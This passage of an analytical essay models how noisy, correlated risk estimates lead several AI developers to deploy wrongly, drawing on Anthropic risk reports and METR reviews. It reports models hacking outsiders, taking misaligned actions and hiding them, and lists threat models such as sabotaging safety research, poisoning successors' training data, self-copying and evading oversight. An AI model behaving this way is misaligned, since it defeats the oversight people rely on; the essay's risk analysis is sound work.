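Company heads also have reasons to choose their words carefully. A high figure can support a call for regulation or make a company look responsible, while a low one can reassure customers, investors and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute in October that involved such a public statement. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, pointed to a letter the company had sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked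 the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter contained an interpretation rather than a probability, but it shows why we can't treat a public statement as a developer's private estimate plus random noise.

### Grades in place of numbers

Developers' risk reports are closer to what the model requires, because they concern specific systems. Anthropic has published several. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". In another assessment, of a newer model, Anthropic again judged the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the newer model take misaligned actions to complete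 difficult tasks, and early versions of that model had in rare cases actively hidden what they were doing.

By August 2026 the grade for misalignment had risen to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally. It considers the threat of a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

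*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Anthropic's argument. Anthropic identifies eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning its successors' training data and copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, misalignment it may have missed that would affect the model's behaviour everywhere, and misalignment it may have missed that would affect behaviour only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors, most of which are graded in words.

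For misalignment that Anthropic knows about, the first factor is high, because the company has seen examples. Its estimate of the overall risk is still low because it expects little harm from these examples and thinks it would probably stop the harm in time. For severe misalignment that affects everything a model does and has gone unnoticed, the argument depends on the first factor, because Anthropic considers such misalignment very unlikely to exist but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does.

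The post's author thinks the most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that's true, seeing no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but if it's false, the evidence is much weaker.

This structure affects how noisy the final estimate is. Suppose a risk is the product of three factors, and a developer's estimate of each is typically off by a factor of two. Each factor then has a σ of about 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, which is almost the same as log-odds when probabilities are small. The product has a σ of 1.2 if the three errors are independent, and 2.1 if they always go in the same direction. Several of Anthropic's claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, so an error in that claim would shift several factors in the same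 direction. The factor of two is an assumption, but even moderate uncertainty about each factor can produce a σ well above 1.

### Anthropic and METR on the same risk

On October 20, 2026, METR published its own judgement of the same misalignment risk. This is as close as the public record comes to two separate estimates for one set of models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved some of the methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

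METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

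Anthropic and METR both graded the same risk "low", but this doesn't show that σ is small, because "low" covers a range of probabilities. If, to use invented figures, Anthropic had 0.1% in mind and METR had 1%, both might still call the risk low, even though their estimates would differ by 2.3 in log-odds, a full σ in the survey. We can't tell from the grades where in the range either estimate lies.

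METR also based its judgement on Anthropic's own account of the evidence, so any mistake in that account could have affected both estimates. METR's doubt about detection makes this more serious. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a grade of "low" even for a considerably more dangerous model, everyone who relied on them would agree, and their agreement would be very weak evidence about the true risk.

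The agreement also may not last. A body that bases its assessment mainly on models' limited capabilities should become more pessimistic as models improve, while one that relies more on safeguards could keep the same assessment. The two bodies could then disagree sharply about a later model, even if they had changed only their views of how capable models are.

METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about another risk, that AI will automate AI research and speed it up dangerously. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found that it did not adequately support the grade of "very low". Anthropic then planned changes to the report. In its August report, Anthropic graded the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the new report, described the grade as staying at "low", which suggests that Anthropic had raised it between the two reports.

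METR had much better access, including to extensive non-public data, when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a system is close to a threshold, even a small σ can put two estimates on opposite sides of it.

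### Errors that don't show up as disagreement

The August report also describes an error that comparing estimates would not have revealed. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed by the company for eleven months. It then revised its grade for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During that time, an outside reviewer who relied on the company's description of its filters would have been too optimistic for the same reason.

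Other shared errors may affect the whole industry. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no agreed way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to work against human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If several developers relied on tests with this flaw, their estimates could be close together and all far too low. A survey would then show a small spread even though σ, which covers the whole error in one developer's estimate, was large.

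So the survey's 2.3 could be too high because of differences in interpretation and disagreements that don't matter for a particular system, or too low because of errors that everyone shares, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Is there a defensible range for σ?

The evidence doesn't show how widely estimates would differ in an actual deployment decision. The most we can do is choose several values with some basis and see how much the answer changes. The survey gives 2.3. The two forecasting questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed gave 1.3 and 1.6. These may be a better guide to how people judge one well-defined event, although neither question was about AI. Developers that test the same system by similar methods might differ by much less, perhaps by 0.5, but no data support that number.

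For nine developers, a true risk of 20% and a limit of 5%, with independent errors, the results are:

| σ in log-odds | Typical lowest of nine estimates | Chance that at least one is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 77% |
| 2.3 | 0.8% | 92% |

Across these values, the chance that someone deploys the system ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%. By comparison, increasing the number of developers from 5 to 20 with σ at 1 raises it from 26% to 71%.

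Researchers could collect better data without knowing the true risk by asking several evaluators for the probability of the same harm from the same system over the same period, before they see one another's answers. Nine answers would still be a small sample. If the errors were normal and independent, the 95% confidence interval for σ would run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the measured value, so a measured σ of 1 would be compatible with nearly every row of the table except the first and the last.

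## What changes when developers' errors are shared or unequal?

Nearly all the probabilities so far are based on the assumptions that developers' estimates are equally noisy, that their errors are unrelated, and that every developer applies the same threshold. Dropping these assumptions can raise or lower the chance of a wrongful deployment.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Suppose every developer's error has a shared part, which is identical for all of them, and a private part of its own. A benchmark that misses some dangerous behaviour adds to the shared part if everyone uses it, while a slip in one company's analysis adds only to that company's private part. If the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the error variance, developer i's error is:

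σ · (√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · X_i)

Here S is one standard normal draw for the whole industry, and X_i is a separate draw for each developer. The shared part has variance ρσ² and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². These add up to σ², so each developer's total error has the same variance as before. ρ is also the correlation between any two developers' errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, splits errors in much the same way to study hiring panels, auctions and panels of AI judges.

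The shared part moves all the estimates up or down together, so it has no effect on which of them is highest. It also averages zero, so it adds nothing to the average of the highest. Only the private parts matter for that average, and they have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ)·σ:

expected maximum = √(1 − ρ) · m(N) · σ

For two developers, this matches the exact result in *Moments of Maximum* (Finch, 2019), √((1 − ρ)/π). With nine developers and ρ = 0.5, the expected maximum falls from 1.49σ to 1.05σ, about what four independent developers would produce. But the error in the highest estimate becomes harder to predict. Its standard deviation rises from 0.60σ to 0.82σ because it now includes the shared error too.

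To get the crossing probability, we first fix the shared part and then average over it. Once S has a definite value, the developers' remaining errors are independent, and the original formula applies with an adjusted gap:

crossing probability = 1 − ∫ φ(s) · Φ((g − √ρ·s)/√(1 − ρ))^N ds, taken over all s

With nine developers and a gap of 1σ, the probability that at least one crosses is 79% if their errors are independent and 52% if ρ = 0.5. The 52% is an average over all values of the shared part of the error. If the shared part is zero, the probability is also 52%. If it is one standard deviation too optimistic, it closes 0.71σ of the gap for every developer, and the probability rises to 98%. If it is one standard deviation too pessimistic, the probability falls to 7%.

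| Correlation (ρ) | Expected maximum (in σ) | Crossing at g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 79% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 65% | 16% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 52% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 39% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

With full correlation, all nine developers have the same estimate, so the last row gives the probabilities for a single developer. Moderate correlation lowers the group's probabilities only part of the way to those values, especially at large gaps. Similarly, in the worked example with a true risk of 20% and a limit of 5%, the crossing probability falls from 42% to 27% when half of the error variance is shared.

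### Being wrong together

When developers share error, a wrongful deployment is less likely to happen, but it involves more developers on average when it does. Each developer has a 15.9% chance of crossing a gap of 1 whatever the value of ρ, so an average of 1.43 of the nine cross. When at least one crosses, the average number is 1.8 with independent errors and 2.7 at ρ = 0.5.

Correlation between developers' errors lowers the expected damage if the first deployment does all the damage. If each deployment adds its own damage, the expected total doesn't depend on the correlation, ρ, and a higher ρ only concentrates the damage in fewer, worse episodes.

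Correlation also makes the group's majority judgement less reliable. At a gap of 1, the chance that at least five of the nine developers wrongly favour deployment is 0.7% with independent errors and 9.5% at ρ = 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that a majority vote tends to reduce systematic bias only if the individual biases are at least partly independent.

### What if the shared error comes on top?

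The table keeps σ fixed, so a larger shared part of the error means a smaller private part. This comparison is right if we know how large developers' errors are in total. In practice we are more likely to know how much developers disagree, which measures only the private part. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this for panels of AI judges, where neither the scores nor the disagreement can identify a common error without an outside reference.

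Suppose we measure the disagreement correctly and mistake it for the whole error, when there is also a shared error of the same size. The total σ is then 1.41 times what we think it is, and ρ is 0.5. The table below measures the distance to the threshold in units of the visible disagreement, for nine developers:

| Distance to the threshold | No shared error | Additional shared error of equal size |
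|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 66% |
| 2 | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 10% |

At a distance of 1, the extra error lowers the crossing probability, because somebody would probably have crossed anyway and shared pessimism sometimes stops everyone. At a distance of 3, it raises the probability eightfold. Shared error is therefore reassuring only if σ already includes it. If σ doesn't, we most underestimate the danger of the systems that seem safely below the threshold.

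### How many independent estimates are nine correlated ones worth?

Statisticians have long described a set of correlated sources by the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that this number can be much smaller than the actual number of sources, and that its upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

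For equally correlated estimates the number is easy to derive. Averaging leaves the shared part of the error untouched and divides the variance of the private part by N, so the average has an error variance of σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

Nine estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 4), or 1.8, independent ones. Adding more estimates can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2. Arbuzov gives an example in which twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

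It would be a mistake to put this 1.8 into the crossing formula. For crossing, the relevant number is the effective N defined earlier, the number of independent developers with the same crossing probability at the same gap. For nine developers, the two measures are far apart:

| Correlation (ρ) | Worth for averaging | Worth for crossing, g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
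| 0.25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference arises because averaging cancels the private errors but keeps the shared one, whereas the highest estimate includes the largest private error. Even a modest shared error soon dominates the average as more estimates are added, but private errors still separate the highest estimate from the rest until the correlation is nearly complete. At large gaps the effective number is even higher, because a crossing usually requires an extreme error, and moderately correlated normal errors are seldom extreme at the same time.

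Adding developers also changes the two numbers by different amounts. At ρ = 0.5, going from 9 developers to 20 raises the number of independent developers the group is worth for averaging from 1.8 to 1.9. For crossing at a gap of 2, it raises that number from 5.8 to 9.5 and the probability of crossing from 12% to 20%. Shared error therefore removes most of what a larger group could learn by pooling its estimates, but much less of the danger from its most optimistic member.

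### When only some developers share an error

Two companies that hire the same evaluator may have closely correlated errors while a third company's error is unrelated to theirs. For three developers, Finch gives an exact formula that allows a different correlation for each pair:

expected maximum = σ · (√(1 − ρ₁₂) + √(1 − ρ₁₃) + √(1 − ρ₂₃)) / (2√π)

This result follows from the earlier argument for three developers, which used half the sum of the pairwise gaps. Each gap is now multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between that pair's errors. If the first two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the third's are independent, the expected maximum is 0.69σ. That is between the 0.56σ for two independent developers and the 0.85σ for three.

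In large groups, correlations between a few pairs of errors have little effect on the maximum. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (Heiny, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies normal draws that each carry two labels, where two draws are correlated only if they share a label. For example, each developer might hire a different pair of evaluators from a large pool. As the pool grows, the maximum behaves like that of independent draws unless the correlation is very close to its upper limit of 0.5. The theorem gives no figure for a group as small as nine. By contrast, an error shared by the whole industry multiplies the expected maximum by √(1 − ρ), however many developers there are.

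Correlations can also be negative, for example if some developers choose methods because they lean the opposite way from their rivals'. This makes the top estimate worse, but not by much. *Mean Width of Regular Polytopes and Expected Maxima of Correlated Gaussian Variables* (Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets, 2015) discusses an old conjecture that no pattern of correlations can raise the expected maximum of N normal draws by more than a factor of √(N/(N − 1)), which is a 6% increase for nine developers.

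### Where shared errors could come from

The most direct evidence concerns AI models that developers use to assess other AI models. These automated judges grade benchmarks and monitor for bad behaviour after release. If different companies' judges make the same mistakes, the companies' safety estimates will share some of the resulting errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the averaging formula makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Some of the errors may be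 reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed.

That 0.39 isn't directly comparable to ρ, because it describes answers marked only right or wrong. Marking them this way discards information about the size of the errors and lowers the correlation. Suppose a model answers wrongly whenever a normally distributed error passes a threshold, and that this happens 32% of the time, as it did for the average model in the test. A correlation of 0.39 between wrong answers then corresponds to about 0.6 between the underlying errors. With ρ = 0.6, the probability that at least one of nine developers would cross the gap is 47% for a gap of 1 and 11% for a gap of 2.

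Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

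Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability rose, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A developer whose judge resembles the system under test may therefore overrate that system, and its rivals may overrate their own systems for the same reason. The models in both studies are now old, and if the trend has continued, today's judges are more alike.

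Agreement between two AI judges can also hide the problem. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims. They took verdicts from the models' text and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose slightly.

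Their formula for joint errors explains why. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Lowering r affects only the second term, which was about half the total in these tests. A second judge from another company therefore helps little if it is less accurate than the first.

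Polling more models doesn't reliably solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

Very different instruments can have nearly unrelated errors. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compared an AI judge with a separate automated auditor on 720 replies. Both were wrong on 27 replies, where independent errors would have produced about 18, and the correlation was only 0.10. But the auditor was wrong on 27% of the replies and the judge on 9%, which means much of that independence came from using a less accurate instrument. Counting a reply as a problem when either one flagged it caught 88% of real problems, compared with 72% for the judge alone, but raised the false-alarm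 rate from 0.4% to 25%.

Benchmarks can introduce shared errors even without an AI judge. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes faults on two public leaderboards that rank AI agents. In one case a grader did not run, and in another the records included an action that the agent never took. The scores still looked normal. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are, but one fault in a popular benchmark would mislead every developer that relied on it.

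Outside evaluators could have a similar effect, and so could common training methods that only teach models to pass the tests. If nine developers adopted the estimates of three independent evaluators, there would be only three estimates, and the crossing probability would be 40% at a gap of 1 and 6.7% at a gap of 2.

None of this gives a measured value of ρ for developers' deployment decisions. A developer's estimate also depends on its staff's judgement, its private data and its beliefs about how people will use the system. For example, if automated grading contributed half of each developer's error variance, those grading errors had a correlation of 0.6 between developers, and everything else was independent, ρ would be 0.3. Arbuzov suggests measuring the errors AI judges share by repeatedly testing them on cases with known answers. That could work for grading transcripts, but not for estimating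 catastrophic risk, because nobody has a set of AI catastrophes with known probabilities.

### One noisy developer among nine

Developers may also differ in how noisy their estimates are. A company with a small safety team and little access to outside evaluators probably makes larger errors than one that spends months on testing. If errors are independent but have different standard deviations, the formula needs a separate factor for each developer:

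crossing probability = 1 − Φ(d/σ₁) · Φ(d/σ₂) · … · Φ(d/σ_N)

Here d is the distance from the true value up to the threshold. If eight developers have the ordinary noise σ and the ninth has 2σ, then a d of 3σ is a gap of 3 for the eight and 1.5 for the ninth, measured in units of each developer's own noise.

| Distance | All nine ordinary | One with twice the noise | One with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
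| 1σ | 79% | 83% | 75% |
| 2σ | 19% | 30% | 17% |
| 3σ | 1.2% | 7.7% | 1.1% |

At a distance of 3σ, the noisy developer has a 6.7% chance of crossing the threshold, and there is a 1.1% chance that at least one of the other eight does. The noisy developer is among the deployers in 87% of the cases where anyone deploys. One noisy developer can therefore multiply the risk sixfold, but making one developer's estimate perfect barely reduces it.

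Averaging the developers' noise hides this. The nine developers' average variance is 1.33σ², equivalent to noise of 1.15σ. If all nine had that noise, the crossing probability at a distance of 3σ would be 4.1%, just over half the true figure.

The same selection effect appears whenever people pick the top of a list of unequally noisy numbers. Arbuzov cites a finding that six of the 50 Pennsylvania schools with the highest test scores were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so it varies more by luck. Arbuzov also calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate beats nine ordinary bidders only if all nine guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, the best-informed developer will rarely be the most optimistic, so its knowledge has little influence on whether somebody deploys.

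### Different thresholds

Developers' thresholds may also differ, for instance because some value the benefits more highly or fear their rivals more. Suppose the thresholds are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of σ, and are unrelated to the errors in the estimates. The difference between a developer's error and its threshold's deviation from the average then has a variance of σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is √2·σ. The calculation is the same as before, but with every gap divided by 1.41:

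| Gap to the average threshold | Same threshold for all nine | Thresholds vary by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 92% |
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 14% |

This much variation needn't be extreme. In the example with a σ of 1 in log-odds and an average limit of 5%, about two-thirds of developers would have limits between 1.9% and 12.5%. If the true risk were 20%, this variation would raise from 42% to 73% the chance that at least one of nine developers deploys.

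When the gap to the average threshold is 2, the most permissive of nine developers typically has a gap of only about 0.5, and would cross on its own about 30% of the time. The same developer may be the most permissive for years, whereas the most optimistic one may differ with each new system. Other people could identify the most permissive developer from its published policies and past decisions, but they couldn't tell in advance which developer would make the largest error.

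A company's risk estimate and its threshold may also be related. If its general outlook makes it both underestimate danger and tolerate more of it, the two effects reinforce each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between optimism and permissiveness, the crossing probability at a gap of 2 is 70%. If companies that tend to be optimistic know this and set stricter limits to compensate, making the correlation −0.5, the probability falls back to 19%. The variation in thresholds then does no harm, because it offsets as much error as it adds.

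Shared errors and varying thresholds will usually occur together. Suppose that half of the error variance is shared, thresholds vary by σ, and the two are unrelated. The crossing probability for nine developers at a gap of 2 is then 42%. The shared error alone would lower it from 19% to 12%, but the differences in thresholds raise it by more than that.

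## How much more cautious should each developer be, and what else lowers the risk?

A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by raising its threshold for going ahead, much as an experienced bidder offers less than its estimate of an item's value. The size of the correction depends on the fact that a developer's decision changes the outcome only if all the others decline.

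### Assuming that the others have declined

Suppose the first deployment does all the good or harm that a system will ever do. If any of the other eight developers deploys it, the ninth developer's choice makes no difference. The ninth should therefore estimate the system's value on the assumption that the other eight have examined their own evidence and declined. Those eight refusals are evidence against the system. The developer can take account of them without knowing what the others decided, because its choice has no effect unless they have all declined.

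The argument comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so even a juror with doubts may conclude that the others have good reasons and join them. In the model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and larger juries may convict the innocent more often.

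*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to scientists who could each publish a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's private impression is right with probability p. Suppose all n scientists simply follow their impressions. If one has a favourable impression and nobody else publishes, the chance that the paper is good is:

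1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

Suppose nine scientists are each right 75% of the time. One scientist's decision to publish matters only if the other eight stay silent. If their silence means that all eight judged against publishing, the chance that publishing is right is about 1 in 2,200, so a scientist who thinks it through should stay silent. But if they all reason this way, they all stay silent whatever their impressions. Their silence then carries no information, and each should publish after all.

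Randomising breaks this circle. By the post's formula, if a paper looks good to one of the nine, they should publish it with a probability of 24%. The chance that somebody publishes a bad paper then falls from 92% to 43%, while a good paper still comes out 83% of the time. A majority vote would do far better, with a 5% chance of publishing a bad paper and a 5% chance of withholding a good one.

Randomising is a clumsy remedy, which the scientists need only because their impressions are either good or bad. A developer whose estimate lies on a continuous scale can demand a higher estimate instead. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, extended the jury model to continuous evidence. They found a single cutoff that every juror can use without any having a reason to deviate, and it is also the best cutoff for the group.

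They also proved that under unanimity the chance of a mistake never falls to zero, however large the jury. That result doesn't hold for normally distributed errors. The largest of N such errors varies less as N grows, so with an enormous number of developers, a high threshold separates good systems from bad ones almost perfectly.

### The best common threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the threshold should be. They assume that, before any testing, the true value V is normally distributed around zero, so half of all systems are worth deploying. They also assume that V has the same standard deviation, σ, as the errors, so both are standard normal when measured in units of σ. Every developer knows these distributions and uses the same threshold T.

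Raising T slightly changes the outcome only when the highest of the developers' estimates is just above T. At the best T, systems in those cases are worth zero on average. If they are worth more than that, T is too high and the group is turning down systems it should deploy, and if they are worth less, T is too low.

A developer that sees an estimate of T, and knows nothing about the others, should expect a true value of T/2, halfway between the estimate and the prior average of zero. The remaining uncertainty about V has a variance of 1/2. Each of the others declines with probability Φ(T − V), so the condition for the best threshold is:

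average of V · Φ(T − V)^(N−1) = 0, where V is normal with mean T/2 and variance 1/2

We can solve this almost by hand for two developers. Given the first estimate, the second has a mean of T/2 and a variance of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so it falls below T with probability Φ(u), where u = T/√6. The average of V · Φ(T − V) works out as (T/2)·Φ(u) − φ(u)/√6, where φ is again the height of the bell curve. Setting this to zero and replacing T with √6·u gives:

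u·Φ(u) = φ(u)/3

The solution is u = 0.221, so T = 0.54. Larger groups require a numerical solution. Bostrom and colleagues report a threshold of 1 for four developers, and the same condition gives about 1.45 for nine.

With a σ of 10 points, each of nine developers should require an estimate of at least 14.5 points before deploying. By itself, an estimate of 14.5 would imply an expected value of about 7 points, but the other eight developers' refusals would lower that to zero. In the original example of nine developers, the most optimistic estimate was +5, so nobody would have deployed.

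The table shows the best thresholds and the average gain per system, counting a system that nobody deploys as zero. Everything except N is in units of σ. A developer with perfect knowledge would gain 0.40 per system on average.

| N | Best common threshold | Expected maximum m(N) | Average gain with a threshold of zero | Average gain with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
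| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Without the correction, nine developers achieve about half as much as one would alone, but with it they achieve more than one would, because they have nine chances to notice a good system. For a system one σ below zero, the chance that somebody deploys it falls from 79% to 6%. Little is lost in exchange, since somebody still deploys a system one σ above zero 97% of the time.

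### Subtracting the average excess, or shrinking the estimate

More simply, each developer could subtract the expected excess, m(N)σ, from its estimate and deploy if the result is above zero. With nine developers, each would deploy only if its estimate exceeded 1.49σ, which is very close to the best threshold. This rule is exactly right for a developer that considers all true values equally likely beforehand. If true values cluster tightly around zero, the best threshold drops to 1.37σ, so the spread of true values hardly affects it.

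The average of the true values matters more. Suppose the typical system is harmful, with true values centred one σ below zero. Even a lone developer should then require an estimate of at least 1σ, and each of nine developers should require about 1.85σ. Subtracting m(N)σ from each estimate would be too lenient because it ignores this average.

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction for the executive who picks the investment with the highest estimate. She starts with a prior distribution for the true values, combines it with her estimates using Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the results. This shrinks each estimate towards the prior average, and shrinks the noisiest estimates most. Smith and Winkler call this method "disciplined skepticism".

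A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the curse with ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. The executive would choose it if she shrank the estimates toward a reasonable prior.

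Shrinkage alone doesn't solve the developers' problem. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, it halves every estimate, so +5 becomes +2.5, which is still above zero. Every developer therefore makes the same decision as before, and the crossing probability at a gap of 1 stays at 79%. The executive sees all her estimates when she chooses, but a developer sees only its own. Shrinkage accounts only for what the developer knew before testing. To account for what the others know, the developer has to assume that they have declined.

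Both corrections need a prior. A company with a long record of similar measurements can check its prior against that record, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a shrinkage method evaluated at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, notes that results are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the prior is wrong. People who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide, so they usually shrink their estimates too little.

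### Capping the group's error rate

Developers can avoid choosing a prior by limiting how often the group makes a mistake. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance that anyone deploys a given harmful system. The hardest case is a system just below the line, because anything worse has a larger gap. If every developer demands a margin of t, in units of σ, the limit requires:

Φ(t)^N = 0.95, so t = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

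A lone developer needs a margin of 1.64σ. Nine developers each need 2.53σ, and twenty each need 2.80σ. Eight other developers therefore add about 0.9σ to the margin a careful developer would keep anyway. Each of the nine can then have at most a 0.57% chance of wrongly deploying a system at the line.

This is much stricter than the best common threshold of 1.45σ, at which someone deploys a system worth zero about half the time. The earlier calculation weighs a point of harm equally with a point of missed benefit, so deploying a system worth zero carries no penalty. A cap suits cases where harm would be much worse than missed benefit, or irreversible. But it also blocks many good systems. With a margin of 2.53σ, the chance that anyone deploys a system one σ above the line is 44%, compared with 97% at 1.45σ. A lone developer with a margin of 1.64σ would deploy that system 26% of the time.

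### What if nobody knows N, σ or the prior?

Misjudging the number of developers, N, reduces the average gain only slightly. If there are really 20 developers and each uses the best threshold for nine, their average gain is 0.33σ instead of 0.35σ.

An error in σ is more serious because every margin is proportional to it. Suppose nine developers accept a 5% risk of catastrophe and want at most a 5% chance that any of them deploys wrongly. With a σ of 1 in log-odds, each should deploy only if it estimates the risk at 0.42% or less. With the σ of 2.3 from the survey of AI researchers, the threshold falls to about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,400. Few developers could defend such a low estimate, so the cap would amount to a ban until estimates improved.

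Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often carry out the full calculation, because humans only approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real project seldom comes as a single number. But a developer that can't calculate the best margin has good reason to think it isn't zero. In the model, nine developers would do much better with a threshold anywhere near 1σ than with the uncorrected one.

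Experiments disagree on whether people make this kind of correction unprompted. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested voters who should have considered what the others' votes would imply if their own vote were decisive. Between 50% and 80% failed to choose optimally, depending on the feedback they received. An earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), reports that the mistake persisted despite experience and hints about being decisive.

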